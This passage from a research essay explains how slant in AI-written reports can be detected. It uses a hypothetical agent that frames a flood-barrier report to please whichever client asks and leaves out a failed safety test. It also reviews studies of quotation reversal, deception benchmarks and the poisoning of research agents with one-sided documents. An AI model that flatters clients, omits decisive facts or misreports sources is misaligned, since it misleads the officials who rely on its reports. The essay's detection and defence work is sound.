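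The researchers also graded 12,318 pairs for even-handedness, using Anthropic's approach, and found 14.5% of them unequal. That figure depends on the judge, since three judges put the even-handed share between 85.9% and 97.2%. The judges agreed that responses were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, where the share fell to between 60% and 75%. All 11 models leaned the same way on these topics, so switching to another model wouldn't have helped.

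For anyone who has only a single report, the most important result in the study is that 88% of all the variance came from differences among the ten neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. The spread stayed the same when the researchers turned off the randomness in generation, so they attributed it to the wording of each request. Even the average of ten passages was an unreliable estimate for one combination of model, language and topic. When the researchers split the passages in half, the two halves correlated at only about 0.4.

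### Two clients and one project file

To test the flood-barrier agent, the agency can attach the same file to two requests that differ in a single word. In one, the client wants extension, and in the other, termination. Both requests should ask for an assessment. If they asked for the strongest case, a one-sided answer would simply be what the client ordered. An agent that likes to please might produce something like this:

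| Item in the file | Client wants extension | Client wants termination |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | "Within expectations" | "A serious failure of cost control" |
| Six favourable findings | Six separate points | One sentence, near the end |
| Failed test | Left out | Opening paragraph |
| Recommendation | Extend, high confidence | Terminate, high confidence |

The first two rows are framing, and the third is omission.

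Suppose readers of the first report come away 85% confident in extension and readers of the second 10% confident. Call these *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>. The difference between the two slants is

(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *e*) − (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *e*) = *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> = 75 points.

The probability that the evidence supports, *e*, cancels in the difference between the two readers' probabilities, so the agency needs no view on the right answer. Any slant that the two reports share also cancels. An agent that favours the contractor whoever is asking might leave both readers at 85%. The difference would then be zero, even if the file supports 30% and both reports are slanted by 55 points.

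Asking for advocacy can expose that kind of fixed lean, since the agent will probably write a better brief for extension than for termination. But given the failed test, the two briefs shouldn't be equally strong, and a grader that rewards equal depth and evidence would push the agent to pad the weaker one. Equal treatment is a reasonable target on many political questions, because people disagree about values as well as facts, but whether a barrier holds water is a factual question.

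Adding a third, neutral request makes the comparison more informative, much as in Amayuelas and colleagues' design. If the agent's neutral report also calls the overrun "within expectations" and puts the favourable findings first, it resembles the brief for extension, and the agency should ask why. There might be a good reason, because the comparison only places the neutral report relative to two other texts the agent wrote and doesn't measure accuracy.

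These tests show the agent's habits, so they can't settle whether the report on the official's desk is slanted. Because the wording of a request matters so much, the agency should repeat both versions with several phrasings. It should also test the agent exactly as deployed, because Anthropic found that the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation can noticeably change how even-handed it is. If someone told the original agent to favour the contractor and the test copy lacks that instruction, the test will show no slant.

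### Before and after an AI edit

Many reports start as a person's draft, which a model then polishes. The draft gives the reviewer an unusually good baseline because it shows what the author meant.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had drafted an essay, received expert comments and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar. They turned every version into an embedding and measured how far and in which direction each revision moved from the draft. The students' own revisions moved a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, even when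 the instruction was to fix only grammar.

An embedding can also move because a text has become more formal, and these texts did, with 40–60% fewer pronouns after a general revision. So the distances alone don't establish that the meaning changed, but the examples are more convincing. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so that it contradicts the conclusion, and deleted the "perhaps". In another essay, a general revision by GPT-5 mini reduced four specific objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect". The same kind of change in emphasis made the flood-barrier overrun seem routine.

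The paper also includes an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who let the model write much of the text than among people who had no model. Those who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how heavily to use the model, and people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

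Rewriting can also favour one side. *Reporting Under Pressure* found that the tone of statistical write-ups shifts more than their facts. Sometimes, though, a text's whole position changes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) counts how often the AI-generated version of a human text switches sides in the debate. For one model and one set of texts about abortion, 16.64% of the texts on one side switched, compared with 1.69% on the other. A classifier assigned the positions, so some of the switches are probably classification errors, but those errors would have to be much more common on one side to explain a nearly tenfold gap.

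An official who has a model tidy up a draft can run this check with ordinary software that marks changes between versions. Most changes will be harmless, but those that affect a "not", a comparison or a hedge are worth reading closely, because correcting grammar seldom requires changing any of them.

### Altered quotations

AI-written articles can misrepresent people's views even in quotations, which the writer only has to copy. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave seven models ten interview statements on a political topic, in mixes ranging from nine left-wing and one right-wing to one left-wing and nine right-wing. The models had to write news articles that quoted at least one statement without distorting it. Across 10,850 articles on 31 topics, every model reversed the speaker's position in 33–38% of its quotations, presenting supporters of a policy as opponents or vice versa.

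The reversals sometimes went mostly in one direction. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, 67% of them made a right-wing speaker appear left-wing, while GPT-4o was close to even at 52%. Plainly worded statements were affected more than indirect ones, which counts against the idea that the models had merely misunderstood the speakers.

Several features of the study probably make the figure higher than an agency would see. The prompt described the model as a journalist with no duty to be neutral, and all seven models are old by now. GPT-4o did the grading and agreed almost perfectly with two human graders, but the researchers checked this on only 150 articles, all about immigration and all written by one model. Still, the models distorted quotations despite an explicit instruction not to.

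A reversed quotation goes beyond framing because it misstates what someone said, and it is also much easier to catch. If the flood-barrier report quotes the contractor's engineer, a program can search the project file for the exact words and flag any quotation it can't find. The program won't flag a quotation that the agent copies correctly but introduces with "the engineer admits" where "the engineer explains" would have been fair.

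## Omission: what the report leaves out of its sources

The most serious fault in the flood-barrier report is that it leaves out the test failure. An omission is information that bears on a report's conclusion and appears in its sources but not in the report. Most of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where hospitals already use models to summarise patient records and can compare each summary with its record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 fabrications.

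Some omissions are harmless. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would reasonably give the user a false understanding. Under that rule, the flood-barrier report could leave out the minor complaint but not the failed test. The rule also works for slant if it requires only that the file contained the fact, not that the agent knew it.

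### Why citation checks miss omissions

A citation checker takes a sentence from the report, opens the source it cites and judges whether the source supports it. According to *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports written by research agents, existing checkers typically cover only sentences with an explicit citation. DEER's own checker extracts the report's claims and, if a claim has no citation, looks elsewhere in the report for one that might support it. This should catch more unsupported statements, but it still checks only claims that the report makes, and the flood-barrier report makes none about the test. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves "no output span to inspect".

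The same problem can be described using precision, the share of the report's claims that the sources support, and recall, the share of the sources' relevant facts that the report includes. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) observe in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that early methods for checking long AI answers concentrated on precision and neglected recall. The flood-barrier report has a precision of roughly 100%, since all eight of its findings are in the file. Its recall of 80% doesn't sound alarming, because a simple count treats the failed test and the minor complaint as equally important.

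Models have been surprisingly bad at finding what is missing from a text, so the obvious check for omissions, giving an LLM judge both the report and its sources, may be unreliable. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showed models both versions and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrong answers. When the researchers inserted lines into poems and code changes instead, all three models they tried scored at least 86%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single omitted finding may be especially hard to detect.

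The researchers suspected that the models missed omissions because attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, but a reviewer can do that only if they already know where the gaps are. These models are all old now, and newer ones would probably do better at spotting missing lines of poetry.

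*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in a more realistic test. It used 500 pairs of clinical notes, with one sound note and one containing a single error in each pair, and measured how often a judge that could read the consultation transcript gave the flawed note the lower score. Chance was 50%. The eight judge designs did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. When judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of the eight designs could pick out notes with omissions at an acceptable false alarm rate. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically didn't fix this.

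Models detected more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. This method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, but still missed most of them. Fox and colleagues had switched off the judge's reasoning in the eight basic designs to keep costs realistic, which may partly explain why those designs performed poorly. A Gemini judge, whose reasoning can't be switched off, detected about 20% of omissions without the listing step, with at most 3.6% false alarms. Both listing methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but mentioned elsewhere. An agent that moved the failed test from the main findings to a passing remark about the schedule might therefore also go undetected by both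 methods.

Dejl and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result when they compared a single prompt with two more elaborate methods, which split the texts into facts or questions and compared them in separate steps. On 50 samples checked by hand, the single prompt's output was fully correct 88% of the time, against 66% and 48% for the others. But that prompt asked for the covered facts as well as the missing ones, so the model still had to go through the source fact by fact. I expect this matters more than the number of model calls. On longer texts, the single prompt sometimes failed to match facts that the source and the answer worded differently.

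### Scoring every finding for manipulation

DECOR, the method by Cai and colleagues that scores text on the four dimensions of Information Manipulation Theory, also starts from the source. It has three steps:

1. A model splits the source into units, each holding one piece of information, and gives each unit a weight *w* of 1 (peripheral), 2 (auxiliary) or 3 (decisive). A unit is decisive if removing or altering it would materially change the reader's conclusion.
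2. A model compares each unit with the report and scores it on quantity, quality, relation and manner. Each score is 0 (no manipulation), 0.33 (low), 0.66 (moderate) or 1 (high).
3. The software averages the four scores of each unit and then takes the weighted average over all units.

For unit *i*, the unit score is

*m<sub>i</sub>* = (*s*<sub>quantity</sub> + *s*<sub>quality</sub> + *s*<sub>relation</sub> + *s*<sub>manner</sub>) / 4,

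and the index for the whole report is

*M* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *m<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*.

The main test set contains 600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in scenarios such as a financial adviser under pressure to misstate a risk. Two experts labelled each response, and 47% were deceptive. The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. DECOR scored 0.935 with GPT-4o as the scorer. The best of five rival methods scored 0.931, and asking GPT-4o directly whether the response was deceptive scored 0.899. On 47 longer dialogues, DECOR scored 0.654 and the best rival 0.597, each with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

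The lead over the best rival is therefore small on the first test and uncertain on the second. The evidence that the design itself helps is stronger. Removing the weights lowered the AUROC on the 600 responses from 0.935 to 0.910, and also removing the step that splits the source into units lowered it to 0.891, slightly below the plain question's score. Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised DECOR's score to 0.974, but the rivals ran only on GPT-4o.

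These figures cover deception in general, so they don't measure how often DECOR would notice a missing finding. Removing quality, the dimension that covers fabrication and distortion, hurt accuracy more than removing any of the other three. The scenarios also contain clues that an ordinary project file would lack. In one, a marketing manager asks for help with a headphone advert, and one of the decisive units is the manager's wish to create the illusion of a steep discount.

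### The flood-barrier report's score

Suppose the weighting model gives the failed test and the cost overrun a weight of 3 and the other eight findings a weight of 1. The report omits the failed test and the minor complaint, so each scores 1 on quantity. It includes the overrun but adds the soothing phrase "within expectations", so the overrun scores 0.66 on manner and 0.33 on quality.

| Finding | Weight | Average of the four scores | Worst of the four scores |
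|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cost overrun | 3 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Minor complaint | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Seven other findings | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 14, so the index is about 1.74 / 14 = 0.12 with averaging, or about 5.98 / 14 = 0.43 if each finding contributes its worst score instead.

Averaging has hidden a fatal omission, so an official who sees the report's index of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 might well conclude that the report is nearly clean. A missing finding scores on only one of the four dimensions, so it can't contribute more than 0.25. A report that left out all ten findings, with no other fault, would have an index of just 0.25.

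Averaging can also rank reports in the wrong order. Suppose a second report mentions the failed test slightly evasively and scores 0.33 on all four dimensions. Its average for that finding is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for leaving the test out. If an agency rewarded low scores, an agent would do better to omit the test than to mention it evasively. Using the worst of the four scores instead gives 0.33 for the evasive mention and 1 for the omission, which correctly ranks the omission as worse.

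Cai and colleagues compared the same two options and found that averaging gave a higher AUROC on the responses with all 15 models they tried. The gains ranged from 0.004 for o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.058 for Qwen3-235B. Their explanation is that models in these scenarios deceive through moderate manipulation on several dimensions at once. I don't think this contradicts the flood-barrier case, because the ablation shows which formula sorts a large set of responses better on average, not that a low index clears a particular report. Using the worst score also has a weakness, since it treats the missing complaint as just as severe as the missing test, and only the weights separate them.

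Even when it uses each finding's worst score, the index still averages over findings. If the file held the failed test and 97 ordinary findings, and only the test was reported unfairly, the index would be 0.03. For conversations, DECOR scores each turn separately and takes the worst score, and a similar rule would suit long files. An official would learn more from a list of the decisive findings with high scores than from any single index.

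DECOR can also miss slant when the report does mention the awkward fact. In one test case, a salesperson's reply admitted that a product wasn't made for sensitive skin but still steered a customer with sensitive skin towards it. DECOR gave every unit a score of zero.

### Learning from past summaries what matters

DECOR uses a language model to decide which findings are decisive. Lin and colleagues instead based that judgement on summaries clinicians wrote before hospitals widely used language models. They collected notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict from the notes alone which sentences a clinician would have covered.

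To check a new AI-written summary, the OmitEHR system ranks all the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of these, and the system shows the reviewer the sentences the summary leaves out.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. The comparison system asked GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every sentence:

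| Result | OmitEHR | Language model rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

A check took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the language model. The price was about a sixth of that for having the same model rate every sentence. Labelling the training data added a one-time cost of $678.

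The clinicians agreed only moderately, and when they rejected a candidate, it was usually because it didn't matter enough. The study also didn't measure what share of all omissions the system finds, because nobody read the complete records to count them. The learned ranking may not be better than a language model's in general, since the two didn't differ significantly on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled themselves.

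An agency could train such a model on old project files and the reports its staff wrote about them, if it had enough of both. The model would learn the staff's oversights along with their judgement. If past reports rarely mentioned failed tests, the model would rank a failed test low, and the check would miss one that the agent had left out.

### Changing one fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method by Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact. It uses a language model to calculate how probable the summary is, given the source. For a summary *S* with *T* tokens (words or parts of words) and a source *X*, the average log-likelihood is

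ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*s<sub>t</sub>* | *X*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The software then replaces the fact in the source, which gives an altered source *X*′, and scores the same summary again. The difference is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′).

A summary that states the fact should fit the altered source less well than the original, so Δ should be clearly positive. A Δ near or below zero suggests that the summary leaves the fact out.

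In the flood-barrier file, the agency could change "failed" to "passed". A fair report that described the failure would contradict the edited file, so its likelihood would fall. The agent's report doesn't mention the test, so its likelihood should barely change. It might even rise, because a confident recommendation to extend fits better with a barrier that passed.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one left out the target fact. Using up to three replacements per fact, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 with four open-weight models, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only read the texts. With a single replacement per fact, the AUROC fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 to between 0.533 and 0.553, close to chance, when the researchers used replacements meant for other examples, so the signal depends on the right fact.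 Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it.

Likelihood also depends on wording. Changing "failed" to "did not pass" in the file would keep the meaning the same, but could still make a report that used the word "failed" less likely. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rewrites that preserved the meaning, the AUROC dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from matching words.

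The test was also narrow. Many of the edited summaries replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters", which is a milder omission than leaving the detail out entirely. The models saw at most 3,500 characters of each source, far less than a typical project file. The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 for single replacements, and worst on the reasons for decisions, at 0.719, though each group had fewer than 25 pairs.

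### Sources and importance

All three methods need someone or something to decide what matters. In COVERAGE-TRACE, a person has to name the fact before the check begins, so the method can only confirm an existing suspicion about the failed test. In DECOR, the weighting model decides how much each finding matters. If it treated the failed test and the overrun as ordinary findings, the flood-barrier index would fall from 0.12 to 0.07. That could easily happen if the model that wrote the slanted report also set the weights.

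Models don't agree by default on which details are important. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric it was 0.662, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more items. Before the agent starts, an agency could write its own rubric in which failed safety tests and budget overruns always count as decisive. The rubric would still miss kinds of findings that the agency hadn't thought of.

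A cautious agency could instead show reviewers everything that might matter, but with long documents this may save them little reading. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's important omissions would go unshown. This meant showing reviewers 26–29% of the source sentences for short radiology reports and doctor–patient conversations, and 62–72% for three sets of longer documents.

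The flags helped in a small study with three clinicians and 75 reviews. Without the tool, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With it, 79.0% were either highlighted by a clinician or flagged by the tool, and a review still took about 11 minutes. But the 79.0% includes flags the clinicians may have ignored. Their own highlights rose only to 60.3%, and that increase could be due to chance.

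The methods also require the sources themselves. The agency has its project file, but if an agent works from the web, someone must save each page as the agent saw it. The agent's notes are not enough, because it may have left out the failed test when taking them. The sources also have to be accurate. Dejl and colleagues point out that their method can penalise an answer for leaving out misinformation. And if the test record had been in a document that the agent never retrieved, comparing the report with its sources would not reveal the omission.

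## One-sided sources: true documents, skewed selection

Suppose the agency has no project file and asks the agent to research the flood-barrier contractor on the web. The agent finds a dozen accurate pages, mostly from the contractor's site and the trade press, and summarises them fairly. A local newspaper covered the failed test, but the article doesn't appear in the agent's search results. The report omits nothing that its sources contain, but it still misleads the official because those sources, taken together, favour the contractor.

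### How a pool becomes one-sided

A small early difference in what an agent reads can grow as it searches. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a public research agent the same documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing evidence first. Each document had a score from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the orders. By the fourth search, the agent was writing different queries in 63.9% of the paired runs.

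The order of sources can also change a model's answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small collections of fictional documents with known answers. They swapped the positions of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Nine models adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often when the result supporting it came first. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

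Those agents could make only three tool calls, which probably made the first result more important. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents search at length and found that the rank of misleading material hardly mattered. The agents endorsed a false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when that material was near the top of the search results and in 64.5% when it was near the bottom.

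A user's guess can also skew the search. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna then found documents supporting the right answer 55.5 points less often, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The test's keyword search may explain part of Luna's result, because it favours documents containing whatever name the agent types in. But *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also describes confirmation bias in how models select evidence to test, as distinct from how they interpret it.

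Even an agent that searches widely may keep returning to the same pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons. People who want to influence AI reports can also plant one-sided material on the web.

### Why fact-checks and injection filters don't help

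Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, ran an automated fact-checker on ordinary passages and on one-sided passages written to be accurate. Of the sentences it could check, it rated 63% as true in the ordinary passages and 73–79% in the one-sided ones. Keeping only the best-supported passages could therefore have left a more one-sided set.

Filters against prompt injection also miss these documents, because the documents contain no instructions. Luo and colleagues point out that defences which look for false content or instructions can't detect manipulation that uses neither.

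### The stance-poisoning experiment

*Factual Yet One-Sided* measured how far accurate documents can push a model's answers, and whether a filter can undo the effect. The study used 210 questions on 42 topics from a public list of controversies, and a collection of about 52,000 documents. It added 588 documents that all argued for one side. Two people checked 252 of these and concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim in them.

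A separate model classified each answer as supporting the proposal in the question (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average,

*s* = (1/|*Q*′|) Σ *v*(*a<sub>q</sub>*),

where *v*(*a<sub>q</sub>*) is the value of the answer to question *q*, and *Q*′ is the set of questions with a usable answer. The researchers excluded refusals and blocked answers, because counting them as 0 would make a model that refuses to answer look neutral. The score equals the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones. If 50% of answers support, 30% are neutral and 20% oppose, *s* is +0.30. A score of 0 doesn't show that the individual answers are balanced, since a model that argued hard for half the proposals and hard against the other half would also score 0.

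The researchers varied how many one-sided documents they added to each topic's *N* existing documents from ProCon, a site that collects arguments on both sides. Adding *n* documents gives a one-sided share of *n* / (*N* + *n*), which averaged 18.9% across the topics at the highest level. The added documents made up a larger share of what the model read, because the retriever ranked them highly. Of the five documents retrieved per question, an average of 1.7 were added ones when these argued for the proposal, and 1.4 when they argued against it.

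When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, the score was +0.043 before the researchers added documents. When the added documents' average share was 6.4%, the score was +0.115 or −0.129, depending on which side they took. At 18.9%, it was +0.373 or −0.325. Four other generators (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick) also shifted towards the added documents.

The filter sits between the search and the model that writes the answer:

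1. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral.
2. The software takes the two highest-ranked documents for, the two highest-ranked against and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a group is short, it looks further down the ranking, as far as rank 50.
3. If there still aren't five documents, it fills the remaining places by rank.
4. An added instruction warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced.

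At a share of 18.9%, Claude Opus 4.8's scores were:

| Added documents argue | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from the quota, presumably because an instruction can't supply arguments the documents lack. Across all four levels and both directions, the full method moved the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350. The two smallest reductions, both at a share of 6.4%, could be due to chance.

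The researchers detected no remaining skew in these tests. With the other four generators, a small lean of +0.045 to +0.063 remained when the added documents supported the proposal, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero for three of the four. The researchers don't know whether the lean comes from the generators, the judge or the style of the documents.

The study also compared the quota with a standard method that picks documents for their varied content. When the added documents argued against the proposal, the standard method selected slightly fewer of them, yet its answers leaned further (−0.148, compared with +0.038 for the quota alone). Five documents picked for varied content can contain quite different arguments that all support the same side.

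The quota depends on the classifier, which mislabelled at least one of the five selected documents for 23–30% of questions. For a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as against the machines. The model therefore received four documents for the machines, one neutral and none against. On a collection with no added documents, answers produced with the filter covered more of the relevant arguments and weren't noticeably less accurate.

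### A choice among twenty documents

Suppose the agency asks whether a town should build flood barriers or restore its wetlands. The agent retrieves 20 documents, of which 14 favour barriers, 4 oppose them and 2 are neutral. The opposing documents are at ranks 4, 9, 13 and 18, and the neutral ones at ranks 7 and 16. Selection by relevance takes ranks 1 to 5. The quota takes ranks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9.

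| Documents | For | Against | Neutral | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 14 | 4 | 2 | +0.50 |
| Five most relevant | 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Quota | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by relevance gives a fairly representative sample here, though partly by luck. If rank were unrelated to stance, the top five would contain no opposing document 28% of the time. The quota guarantees that the sample includes the opposing side, but the sample then no longer shows that most of the documents favour barriers.

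Whether that information matters depends on where the 14 documents come from. If ten of them repeat one manufacturer's press release, there are five independent sources for barriers and four against, so the quota is nearly fair. If they are 14 separate studies, the quota understates the case for barriers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for an LLM judge that could tell these situations apart. The judge traces each source to its "evidence root", such as the original interview, experiment or dataset, and counts roots instead of websites. A filter could do the same before choosing its five documents.

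### Who decides what is contested

The main objection to a quota is that it creates false balance when the evidence is lopsided. In the earlier leaking barrier case, a quota could give the contractor's engineer as many places as the five independent tests. The researchers reply that they designed the method for controversial questions, where evidence supports several positions and people don't agree on a single answer.

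That limit is reasonable, but someone has to decide which questions fall within it. The experiment doesn't test that decision, because its topics came from a ready-made list. The decision can easily go wrong. Wu and Saxena name vaccine safety as a "genuinely contested" question, alongside climate policy and financial regulation. Yet their own example of an unmanipulated answer describes the HPV vaccine as having an established safety profile, based on extensive trials and the monitoring of millions of doses. A quota for that question would give the vaccine's critics as many places as this evidence.

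If the model decides which questions are matters of debate, its own leanings determine which views get equal space. An official who makes that decision and wants to keep the contractor can call the leak a matter of debate. Deciding claim by claim would help, since many questions mix facts and values. The agency could also state in the report where it applied a quota and how many documents it found on each side, so that readers can disagree with the choice.

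Weighting is an alternative to fixed places. Xiao and colleagues count every document equally when they calculate a pool's average stance, but they call this a convention and say weighting documents by quality or duplication would also work. With weighting, a pool would still lean to one side if the evidence did, but someone would still have to set the weights before seeing which side the weights favour.

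### Filtering out planted passages

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, doesn't require anyone to define a neutral answer. It starts with passages that take different views on one topic, converts them into embeddings, and finds the direction in which they vary most. A passage *d* gets a polarisation score,

PS(*d*) = **u** · *E*(*d*),

where *E*(*d*) is its embedding and **u** is that direction. On 350 passages, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of stance.

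BiasDef relies on the assumption that planted passages are both unusually relevant to the question and unusually one-sided. It finds the relevance cut-off where the passages above and below differ most in stance, discards those above it, and passes the most relevant of the rest to the model. This reduced the shift in the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6 compared with no defence, depending on the model and dataset. For more than 70% of questions, none of the planted passages reached the model.

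Even when nobody had planted anything, the filter reduced recall, a measure of how much relevant material reaches the model, from 0.64 to 0.56. BiasDef also treats the original collection as its baseline, so it isn't designed to correct a pool that was one-sided from the start. If most of the ordinary pages about the flood-barrier contractor come from the contractor, a quota would at least make the system look for criticism further down the ranking.

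### Checking the pool with another search

An agency that owns the whole archive can compare what the agent read with everything it could have read. Xiao and colleagues' method for this, CESS, predicts the stance of every document in the pool, then corrects the prediction using the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to open. With the public research agent, the average error in estimating the pool's stance fell from 0.573, using a simple average of the documents read, to 0.229 with CESS. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.240, so most of the gain came from having a list of all the documents, which nobody has for the open web.

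Reviewers can run a second search to check for skewed sources, but its results are easy to misread. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of web addresses cited in both, divided by the number cited in either. The median was just over 0.01, which for reports of typical length means one or two shared addresses out of about 79 in each. The median overlap in named entities, such as organisations and products, was higher, at 0.12. The study covers only one system and one prompt, but it suggests that two different lists of sources are no sign of skew. Reviewers should compare the reports' findings instead, because different pages can report the same fact.

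Agreement between searches can also mislead. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) suggests treating papers that recur across runs and models as a "high confidence set". But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a page may recur only because search engines rank it highly. Searches that use the same index also share its gaps. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested agents on finding papers that could inspire new research. The search tool's top 100 results contained 70% of the target papers, and the agents found almost none of the others.

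Rechecking a report against the same sources has similar limits. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, adding one misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Having a second agent check each claim with access to the same sources reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The added documents were false, so the second agent had something to refute. If they had been true but one-sided, a claim-by-claim check would mostly have confirmed them.

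A wider search seems more promising. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that checks claims against the broader literature, partly because a report's cited sources may be cherry-picked. On the paper's benchmark, the agent was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than an earlier research agent adapted to the same task. But the benchmark tests whether individual claims are correct, and none of these studies measured how often an independent search reveals that a set of true documents is one-sided.

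Telling the second agent to look for contrary evidence may help, depending on the model. When Xiao and Yu gave this instruction after suggesting a wrong answer, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the contrary evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

To check the report on the contractor, the agency could give the second agent a different search engine, withhold the first report from it, and ask it specifically about failed tests and cost overruns. If the second agent finds the newspaper article, the official knows that the first set of sources lacked a decisive fact. If it finds nothing, the official learns much less, because the newspaper may be missing from both search engines.

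## Conclusion drift: verdicts that go beyond the evidence

Suppose the agent finds every relevant document, plainly reports the failed test and the cost overrun, and still recommends with high confidence extending the flood-barrier contract. An official may notice this conclusion drift by reading the whole report, but not by reading the recommendation alone.

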